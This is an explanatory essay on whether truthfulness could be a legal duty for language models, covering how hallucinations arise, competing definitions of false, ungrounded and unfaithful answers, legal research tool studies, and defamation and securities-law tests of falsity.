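# Can Truthfulness Be a Legal Standard for Language Models?

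## What would a legal duty of truthfulness demand of a language model?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. The answers are fluent and often right, but some contain false statements, and lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the law should hold anyone responsible for those statements. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched European Union law for a duty to tell the truth that would apply to language models in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They found only scattered duties, mostly for particular sectors, professions or state bodies, and proposed a new one for the companies that provide language models. Governments, including the United States federal government, have since put words such as "truthful" into their rules.

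### How a language model produces text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts its internal settings to improve these predictions. To write an answer, the software picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, that a program can verify. They then combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models to a chat window and web access.

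Training a model to predict text rewards output that resembles the training text, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the 364 wrong dates for each person look as plausible as the right one.

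Kalai and colleagues proved that such errors arise even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that sorts an even mix of valid statements and errors. The rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies that mix, so it will generate falsehoods where no pattern separates true statements from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Real training text makes the problem worse. Where a correct fact is rare or appears in inconsistent forms, a false continuation can be more probable, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). These errors are usually called "hallucinations", though researchers use the word for different faults.

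Readers often cannot detect a language model's errors. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper on poetry and environmental change. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops with two community groups and contains neither that figure nor anything about memory. Illingworth noticed the error because he had written the paper himself.

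The answers described so far come from what the model retained in training. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's files and places the passages it finds next to the user's question before the model answers. The model still predicts the next fragment, but the passages shift the probabilities. This brings in facts that are newer or more obscure than anything in the training text.

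Answering from memory and reporting a document correctly are separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored them separately. OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of factual questions correctly from memory but scored only 36% on a test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% from memory and 62% on the document test. On questions that called for a web search, o3 scored 75% and Claude 73%. A single figure for "accuracy" would have hidden these differences. Newer models have since replaced both o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

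Retrieval also passes on the faults of its sources. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy goods from about 151 brands, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When a risky site appeared, the chatbot recommended buying there in 57% of cases and warned against it in 9%.

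### The parts of a legal duty

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot wrongly answers that they are, and the customer falls ill. Whether anyone has broken a duty of truthfulness depends on what the duty specifies.

The law professor Cary Coglianese divides every regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences (*Regulation's Four Core Components*, The Regulatory Review, 2012). A duty of truthfulness needs a fifth component, a method of proof, because no instrument measures falsehood the way a gauge measures smoke. A court might consider the five in this order: what the duty requires, who owes it, what proves a breach, who decides, and what consequences follow.

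A legal duty of truthfulness can require a result, such as making no false statements about drug interactions, or a means, such as connecting a pharmacy's chatbot to a current drug database. A pharmacy can meet the second requirement and its chatbot can still give a wrong answer. The duty can also cover more than false statements. Wachter and colleagues direct their proposed duty at "careless speech", which includes answers that are strictly correct but leave out vital context, or that present one school of thought as the whole subject.

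The duty has to fall on a person or a company, because a model cannot pay damages or obey a court order. The developer controls the training, while the pharmacy controls the instructions, the documents and the decision to offer the service. A rule that names only "the AI" lets each blame the other.

Proof requires a reference source, meaning the record or body of evidence used to check the answer. For the two medicines, that might be the official product information as it stood on the day of the conversation. Proof also requires a record of what the chatbot wrote, because models can give different answers to the same question. An investigator who repeats the question a month later may get a correct reply.

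A court hearing a lawsuit, a public authority, or a private standards body may decide whether the duty has been breached. The consequences can include compensation, fines, and orders to change the product. Coglianese distinguishes a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for a small breach as for a large one, from a penalty that grows with each unit of harm. The choice matters for a system that answers millions of questions, because even a small charge per false answer adds up quickly.

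A duty must also settle how much fault it takes to be liable, and the law has three common approaches.

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. If a ladder breaks because of a manufacturing defect, the maker can owe compensation even if its inspections were excellent. Under negligence, people are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so a driver who hits a cyclist pays if a reasonable driver would have avoided the collision. A duty of process requires certain steps but not a particular outcome. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* gives the example of a food-processing company that has to assess the safety risks in its operations and draw up plans to reduce them.

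Under strict liability, the pharmacy chain would have to compensate the customer once the false answer and the injury were clear. Under negligence, the outcome would also depend on questions such as whether the chain had tested the chatbot on drug interactions and whether an affordable check would have caught the mistake. Under a duty of process, the chain would have to produce its test plan and records. If those were in order, it would have complied, and the customer would need another ground for compensation.

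### One statement, a whole system, or an advertisement

Coglianese points out that a pollution rule can set its limit for each smokestack or for the whole factory. Under a factory-wide limit, one smokestack may emit more as long as the average stays low enough. Similarly, a truthfulness rule can apply to each of a model's outputs or to its outputs as a whole. A third kind of rule regulates the company's own publicity instead of the model's output.

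A statement duty concerns a single claim that someone can check separately from the rest of an answer. Defamation law, which protects people's reputations against false statements, already works like this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law can deal with chatbots, without new rights, legal categories or legislation, when a model invents an accusation against a real person.

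A system duty limits how often the system errs across many questions. Suppose the law allows false answers to 2% of questions and the pharmacy's chatbot errs on 1%. If it answers a million questions a year, it gives 10,000 false answers and still complies. Under a statement duty, each of those answers could be a breach. The system duty suits a regulator who wants to lower the total harm, but offers little to a customer who received one of the false answers. Compliance also depends heavily on which questions are used to measure the error rate. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its knowledge test in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A legal limit tied to that test would have put some previously compliant systems in breach.

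A marketing duty concerns what a company tells the public about its system. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google both stress accuracy when they launch models. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises unmatched speed and accuracy in demanding professional work. Companies can also change published figures after a launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's evaluation results and went on changing others. Such a change may be an honest correction, but a marketing duty would require the company to have had evidence for each figure when it published it.

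This is the most familiar of the three duties because, as Wachter and colleagues observe, advertisers already owe limited duties of truth. It is also the easiest to satisfy without improving the chatbot's answers, since a company can promise less or add a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes.

The table sets out a typical form of each duty for the pharmacy's chatbot.

| | Statement duty | System duty | Marketing duty |
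|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | No false claim in the answer to this customer | An error rate below a set limit | No misleading claim about the chatbot's reliability |
| Who owes it | The pharmacy, the developer or both | The pharmacy or the developer | Whichever company made the claim |
| What proves a breach | The conversation record and a reference source | A test on a sample of questions | The advertisement and the company's test results |
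| Who decides | Usually a court | Usually a regulator | A consumer authority or a court |
| What follows | Compensation or a correction | A fine, or an order to repair or withdraw the system | A fine or an order to change the advertisement |

### Why have a duty at all?

The argument for a duty begins with scale. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a certain question, the error can reach far more people than one adviser's mistake.

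People also rely on the answers. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if it is badly wrong, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions about small visual details in films. With advice from a systematically wrong AI, participants answered correctly a third as often and felt more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus.hu's Hungarian report, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. The researchers deliberately chose obscure questions and bad advice, so the result measures how far people follow a wrong answer, not how often they encounter one.

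The third argument is that companies have weak reasons to correct errors. Wachter and colleagues argue that developers build for engagement and usability, and add safeguards mainly to limit their own liability. The harm from a subtly wrong answer is usually small and spread over many people, few of whom will notice it and even fewer of whom will sue. Public corrections do not reliably fix models' errors either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims in circulation and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on those claims.

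A legal duty of truthfulness faces serious objections. Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox" in which users check a system less as it becomes more accurate, so the errors that remain do more damage. This is a stronger reason to combine accuracy with signals of uncertainty than to have no duty. Brent Mittelstadt, one of the three scholars behind the 2024 proposal, warns in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* that the restrictions companies already place on their models let a few large firms decide which sources are reliable and what is true. A badly designed duty could increase those firms' power. He and his co-authors therefore want public involvement in how companies align their models with the truth.

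The hardest problem is wording the duty, because the obvious rule, "do not output falsehoods", leaves open what counts as false. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy usually means agreement with a chosen, up-to-date set of data, while truth is a wider and more disputed idea. Two drug references may disagree about the same pair of medicines, or a combination may be safe for most adults but dangerous for a few. The pharmacy cannot tell from the rule which reference to follow, or whether "yes, they are safe" is a falsehood in such cases.

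A model can also easily obey the same rule by staying silent. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. In a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, a version of Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 1%. That rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it guessed instead of declining.

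## How do false, ungrounded and context-unfaithful answers differ?

A pharmacy's chatbot can copy a sentence correctly from an outdated leaflet and still give a customer false information. Whether the chatbot has failed depends on what its answer is supposed to match. A claim is false if it does not match the facts, whatever text the model was given. It is ungrounded if an identified source does not support it, even if it happens to be true. An answer is context-unfaithful if it disagrees with the text supplied for the task, even if that text is wrong. Researchers have used "hallucination" for all of these faults and have changed its main meaning more than once.

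### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Researchers in machine translation used the word "hallucination" for output that was disconnected from its source. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation systems sometimes produced text "completely untethered from the source material". A bilingual reader could detect this by comparing the two texts, without checking whether either was true, because an accurate translation of a false sentence is still a correct translation. Even in this narrow field, researchers worked with several overlapping definitions, according to *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022).

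Summaries raised a harder problem, because a good summary may contain things that the document does not. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted every unsupported part of a summary as a hallucination, even if it was true. One model summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and added that the election was in 2016. The year was correct, but it counted as a hallucination because the article did not give it. The BBC's own one-sentence summary also contained information that was not in the article.

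Human annotators then read summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some generated by four systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations in this sense. Most of these hallucinations added information that was not in the article, and more than 90% of those additions were wrong. Maynez and colleagues still argued that true additions were acceptable if they improved the summary, but reported that researchers disagreed about this.

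They also distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which garble information from the document, from "extrinsic" ones, which bring in information from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) turned this into a test of whether the output contradicts the source. Suppose an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the article, so the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article neither supports nor contradicts this, the addition is extrinsic, though it may well be true.

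The two versions can classify the same sentence differently. One system described Goldsmith's rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classified this error as intrinsic because the system had scrambled details from the article. Readers could not tell from the article whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the error seems extrinsic under the later version.

With the arrival of chatbots, many people began asking questions without supplying a document, so the answers could be compared only with the facts. By 2023, language model researchers were using "hallucination" only for statements that were untrue or impossible to verify, according to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023). *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) kept both meanings by dividing hallucinations into those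 of "factuality" and those of "faithfulness".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate hallucination from factual error again. It reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" is false, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

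This definition is useful to engineers because missing knowledge and invention need different remedies. As a legal test, it has two serious weaknesses. An outsider usually cannot apply it, because most developers do not disclose their training sources, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that researchers, too, generally do not know whether the training data contains the answers to popular sets of test questions. The definition also excuses any falsehood that some part of the training data supports. A developer could comply by never updating its model, even though its answers would become less accurate each year.

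Other researchers define these categories differently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality, combining two categories that Bang and colleagues had separated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, call even an entirely true answer a "procedural hallucination" if the model reached it through flawed reasoning or without evidence in its training data. A model that correctly guessed a stranger's birthday would be hallucinating under this definition.

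In its voluntary guidance for companies, NIST uses "confabulation" instead of "hallucination", which some people who commented on the guidance said attributes human characteristics to software. NIST defines confabulation as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and extends the term to output that diverges from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. "Confabulation" therefore covers both falsity and context-unfaithfulness, much as "hallucination" did.

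If a legislature prohibited "hallucinations" without defining the term, a court would have to choose among these meanings. Each side could cite published research to support the meaning it preferred.

### A definition that requires a reference source

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state what a model's answer is supposed to match before they count errors. In their opening example, a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who studies general knowledge might disagree because the reply is true.

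Their definition starts with a *reference world model*, which specifies what counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, a computer program or a body of facts about the real world. Formally, it consists of the possible states of that world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations can occur. For the question about Holmes, it could contain the London of the stories, the real London, or both.

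A *view function* then selects the part of this world available to the model for a particular request, here the sentence about Baker Street. The view can also be empty. In another of their examples, a model without any documents answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, so the claim is false even though the model had no access to the record.

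The *conflict policy* ranks the sources for cases where they disagree. For example, the answer that Holmes lives in Baker Street is correct if the supplied sentence outranks outside knowledge, but incorrect if outside knowledge ranks higher, because Holmes is fictional and doesn't live anywhere.

Finally, a *truth function* *T* labels each claim in the answer true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy. An answer *y* to an input *x* is a hallucination if and only if its set of claims, *C(y)*, contains at least one claim *c* for which *T(x, c)* = false. The statement that Holmes has no address is false under the policy that favors the supplied sentence, and true under the policy that favors the real world.

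Under the formal test, a claim with the third label, unknown, does not count as a hallucination. In another example, a model has a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 film and has no real capital. The model still names a capital and adds that two million people live in the country. The claim about the capital is false, but Liu and colleagues label the population claim unknown because nothing in the reference world determines whether it is true. If the model had given only the population, the test would have found no hallucination. A lawmaker worried about invented details might not accept that result.

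Legislators who wanted to regulate false answers would have to settle each of these components. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they would have to decide whether the reference world includes medical journals as well as the official product information. For the view function, they could judge the answer only against the documents the pharmacy supplied, or they could require the pharmacy to supply current ones. For the conflict policy, they would decide whether yesterday's safety warning outranks last year's product leaflet. For the truth function, they would decide whether a claim that no source settles is a breach, is permitted, or is permitted only if the chatbot labels it as uncertain.

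Someone also has to divide the answer into claims, and Liu and colleagues leave this to whoever designs the test. "These medicines are safe together for most adults" might be only a claim about most adults, or it might also imply that they are safe for this particular customer. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes vague hedges such as "probably safe", but "70% likely to be safe" is a checkable claim about probability.

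The framework does not determine which reference world or conflict policy is right. Liu and colleagues accept that conflict policies can be subjective and that no complete reference world exists for open-ended questions. They propose using bounded sources with a fixed version, such as a set of clinical guidelines. A regulator who followed this proposal would test whether answers agree with a named source. Agreement is easier to prove than truth, but how well the test protects the public would depend on the quality of the source.

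Under Liu and colleagues' formal test, a false claim counts as a hallucination whatever caused it. Elsewhere, however, they reserve the term for errors caused by an incorrect internal picture of the world, and exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but its training has rewarded confident answers. This narrower definition would be hard to apply in court because nobody can tell those causes apart by reading the answer. The formal test is more practical for a regulator, who can apply it using a conversation record and a reference source.

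### The last ferry

Suppose a city offers visitors an assistant built on an outside developer's model. When someone asks about ferries, the city's software gives the model a page written by the ferry company. The page lists the last departure at 22:00, but the schedule changed yesterday, and the last ferry now leaves at 21:30. The ferries also carry bicycles, which the page does not mention. The table lists six possible answers to "When does the last ferry leave?" with a judgment of each.

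| Answer | False today? | Unsupported by the page? | Contradicts the page? | Confabulation under NIST's definition? | Who might be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "22:00" | Yes | No | No | Yes | The ferry company or the city |
| "21:30" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, or the developer |
| "21:00" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer, perhaps also the city |
| "22:00, and bicycles are allowed" | The time is false; the bicycle claim is true | Only the bicycle claim | No | Yes, because of the time | The ferry company or the city for the time; the developer or the city for the addition |
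| A refusal | No | No | No | No | The city or the developer, for poor service |
| "Usually in the evening" | No | No | No | No | The city or the developer, for poor service |

Each of the older definitions corresponds to one column. Maynez and colleagues would count answers containing material the page does not support, and the 2022 survey's "intrinsic" errors are those that contradict the page. The definition from Liu and colleagues matches the "False today?" column if the current timetable takes precedence. If the page takes precedence, it matches the "Contradicts the page?" column, with the bicycle claim labeled unknown.

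Under NIST's definition, "22:00" is a confabulation because it is false, and "21:30" is one because it diverges from the input. A law that used this definition to prohibit confabulation would leave the city's assistant no lawful way to state a departure time. NIST wrote the definition to help organizations look for risks, and counting both answers does no harm for that purpose, but a compliance standard would need a policy for cases where the input conflicts with the facts.

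The answer "22:00" could leave a visitor stranded. Retraining the model would not prevent this, because the model correctly reported the page it was given. If the ferry company had not updated its page, the error began with the company. If the company had updated the page on time but the city's software was still using last week's copy, the city is more likely at fault. An investigator would need to know when the company changed the page and when the city last copied it.

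"21:30" is the answer the visitor needs, but whether the system worked properly depends on how it produced that answer. The city may have connected the assistant to a live departures board and instructed the model to use the board if it conflicted with the page. In that case the system worked well, because the board supports the answer even though the page does not. If the model had only the page and misread it, the answer was correct by luck. The visitor has no loss to claim for, but a regulator might still care, since the same model will misread other pages. The conversation looks the same in both cases, so only the record of what the model received can show which one occurred.

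Both the page and the timetable contradict "21:00", so the model is probably at fault. The city may share the blame if it chose the model without testing it on timetables. Although "21:00" fails every test in the table, it only makes the visitor wait half an hour on the quay, whereas the faithful answer, "22:00", leaves the visitor paying for a night's lodging. None of the definitions measures how much harm an error does, so a law would have to deal with severity separately.

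The bicycle claim shows why fault has to be assigned to individual claims rather than whole answers. The ferry company is responsible for the time on its page but not for the bicycle claim, which it never wrote. If the company had banned bicycles and a cyclist had relied on the answer, the cyclist's complaint would be against the developer, whose model added the claim, or the city, which could have restricted the assistant to the page.

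The refusal and the answer "usually in the evening" contain nothing false and pass every test in the table. A visitor who receives either and arrives at 21:45 still misses the boat. The city may have written overcautious instructions, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid definite answers, but a rule against falsehood does not cover either failing.

### Testing correctness and support separately

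Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, drew a similar distinction when testing products that lawyers were paying for. The products were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal documents before answering. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without retrieval.

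The vendors had advertised their tools as a remedy for hallucination but did not agree on what the word meant. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use it only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. Another described hallucinations as plausible answers that were completely false. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The researchers observe that a tool would meet that standard even if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, in reply to every question.

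The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick questions to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024, and people with legal training scored the answers by hand. Another scorer, using only the written instructions, labeled a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label in 85% of cases.

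Each answer was first labeled incorrect if it contained any factual error, a refusal if it declined to respond or didn't address the question, and correct otherwise. Correct answers were then labeled by their citations. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing.

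Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete, because neither contains a false claim about the law or a source. Under this scheme, the ferry answer "21:30" would be a hallucination if it cited the outdated page and incomplete if it cited nothing.

Magesh and colleagues' idea of grounding is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the model received. Lexis+ AI, for example, described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that described the old test and had not itself been overturned. A computer scientist could call the answer grounded, just as "22:00" is grounded in the ferry company's page. Magesh and colleagues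 called it a hallucination because a lawyer needs the law that applies now.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions, hallucinated on 17% and left 18% incomplete. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but left 62% incomplete, partly because it searched a much smaller collection. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, and on 58% in an earlier Stanford study, so one model's rate can vary widely with the test.

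Length also affected the results. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include the single error that makes the whole answer count as wrong. The definition from Liu and colleagues also penalizes longer answers in this way. A legal limit on the share of answers with an error would therefore favor short answers in a way that a limit on the share of false claims would not.

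The researchers also looked for the causes of the errors, which bear on who should fix them. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's. A vendor can improve its own search, but faulty reasoning may come from a model it rents, and Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. These causes overlap, and the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not exactly which passages the model had received. A customer who sued would face the same difficulty unless a court ordered the vendor to disclose its records.

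The error rates are now out of date. The researchers chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. The answers from Lexis+ AI were already changing during the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. Estimating such rates fairly is a separate problem, but the scoring method does not depend on the age of the tools. A regulator could use it on a current product if the rule named the body of law and the date against which to check each answer.

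## Does the law need a settled theory of truth?

A rule that names a reference source gives a court something to compare with a chatbot's answer. A critic could object that the comparison proves only agreement with a document, and that a law on truthfulness must first establish what truth is. Philosophers don't agree on what truth is or even, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on whether it poses a metaphysical problem. Common law courts have nevertheless heard lawsuits over false and damaging statements since the sixteenth century, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990).

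### Four theories of truth

The correspondence theory holds that a claim is true if it matches the facts, and the coherence theory holds that it is true if it fits a wider set of beliefs. Pragmatic theories connect truth with how people investigate and make assertions. C. S. Peirce proposed that people will accept true beliefs "at the end of inquiry", while William James defined truth by usefulness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* explains. Deflationists believe that all these theories wrongly assume truth has a nature to explain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021). For a deflationist, calling the sentence "the ferry leaves at 21:30" true is just saying that the ferry leaves at 21:30.

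Suppose again that the last ferry leaves at 21:30 and the city's assistant answers "22:00". A correspondence theorist would call this false because no ferry leaves at 22:00. A coherence theorist would say it conflicts with the current timetable, the crew's working hours and what passengers saw on the quay. Peirce would expect anyone who kept investigating to reject it. James could point out that a visitor who relied on it would miss the ferry, and a deflationist would check when the ferry leaves. They would all judge the answer false, and the same timetable and witnesses would persuade any of them.

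The theories give different results in more unusual cases. A set of conspiracy theories can be coherent, so lawmakers who adopted the coherence theory would have to specify whose beliefs count, and would end up naming a reference source anyway. A crude reading of James would make a comforting falsehood about a medicine true, which is a good reason not to define truth as usefulness in a statute. If all the evidence about an event has disappeared, a correspondence theorist can hold that a claim about it is still either true or false, while a follower of Peirce may doubt that it is either. A court doesn't have to settle that dispute as long as it knows which side loses when nobody can prove the claim.

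### How courts establish falsity

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a statement is true, the side with the burden of proof loses. In US defamation cases about matters of public concern, a person who sues a media company must prove that the statement was false. The US Supreme Court has accepted that this rule protects some false statements that nobody can prove false. It considered the opposite rule worse, because publishers who had to prove every statement true would avoid public controversies for fear of unjustified liability. The Court has not decided whether the same burden applies when the defendant is not a media company, which matters for chatbot developers.

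Courts also need a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, the person suing only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A public official who sues for defamation in the United States needs clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

These rules would often decide a case about a chatbot. Suppose studies conflict on whether two medicines are safe together, and a pharmacy's chatbot has told a customer they are. The customer can't prove the answer false and the pharmacy can't prove it true, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A legislature has to choose which side that is, but it can do so without a theory of truth.

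*Milkovich* also shows how courts separate fact from opinion. In 1974, several people were injured in a fight at a high school wrestling match in Ohio. The coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it, and a newspaper columnist wrote that he had lied under oath. Ohio's courts eventually treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page under the words "TD Says" (TD were the columnist's initials). The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the column could support a lawsuit because the accusation was "provable as false". A jury could compare what Milkovich had told the state athletic association with what he later told a judge.

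The test depends on what a statement implies, so the words "in my opinion" do not protect a speaker. "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar" implies that the mayor has told untruths, which evidence can confirm or refute. The Court contrasted this with the opinion that the mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which no evidence can refute. The test also excludes obvious exaggeration. When a newspaper reported that some people had called a property developer's bargaining position "blackmail", even a careless reader would have understood that nobody was accusing him of the crime.

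Defamation law tolerates small errors as well. Under the doctrine of substantial truth, a statement does not count as false if its gist is accurate. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about altered quotations. If a chatbot reports that someone stole $10,000 when the court record gives $9,800, the error makes no real difference to the person's reputation. If it says the person committed a theft they only witnessed, the gist is wrong even if the date, place and sum are right. A benchmark that counts wrong details could give the second answer a good score even though a court would likely treat it as false.

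An opinion can also mislead people about the evidence behind it. This was the issue in the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The relevant statute made companies liable for making untrue statements of fact to investors or omitting facts that investors needed to avoid being misled.

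The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. "The coffee is hot" expresses certainty, while "I think the coffee is hot" allows for error. An opinion can still make a company liable in three situations:

- The speaker does not actually hold the opinion.
- The sentence contains a false fact. For example, a chief executive might say she believes her televisions are the sharpest on the market because they use a patented technology, when there is no such patent.
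- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis of the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if the company never consulted a lawyer.

The third ground has limits. A company does not have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved the practice, because reasonable investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting facts. They also read an opinion together with the warnings around it. The Court sent the question of whether Omnicare had misled anyone back to the lower courts.

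*Omnicare* interprets a statute about selling shares, but lawmakers could borrow its reasoning. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot writes, "I believe these medicines are safe together." Sincerity is a poor test here because a court cannot question a program about its beliefs. The basis of the answer is easier to examine. Most customers would assume that the chatbot had consulted a drug database, and the pharmacy's records can show whether it did. If it did not, the answer could be misleading despite the words "I believe". The pharmacy could avoid this by having the chatbot say that it has not checked.

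### Which outputs can a court check?

The "provable as false" test works better for some kinds of output than for others. The table gives an example of each kind, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of output | Example | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | "Regulators approved this medicine in 2012." | The approval record |
| Changing fact | "The last ferry leaves at 21:30." | The timetable in force when the assistant answered |
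| Disputed science | "This supplement slows memory loss." | Perhaps nothing yet, though a claim about what the studies found is checkable |
| Prediction | "Ferry fares will rise next year." | Later events; until then, only the stated reasons are checkable |
| Value judgement | "The fares are unfair." | Nothing, though the fares themselves are checkable |
| Fiction | "The ghost ship sails at midnight." | Nothing, if the user asked for a story |

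The same sentence about the ferry can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday if the timetable changes. Philosophers disagree about whether truth belongs to sentences or to the timeless propositions they express, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2004) explains. A court can avoid this dispute by attaching a date and a place to the claim. It then needs a record of the timetable from that date, which a website that overwrites its old pages will not provide.

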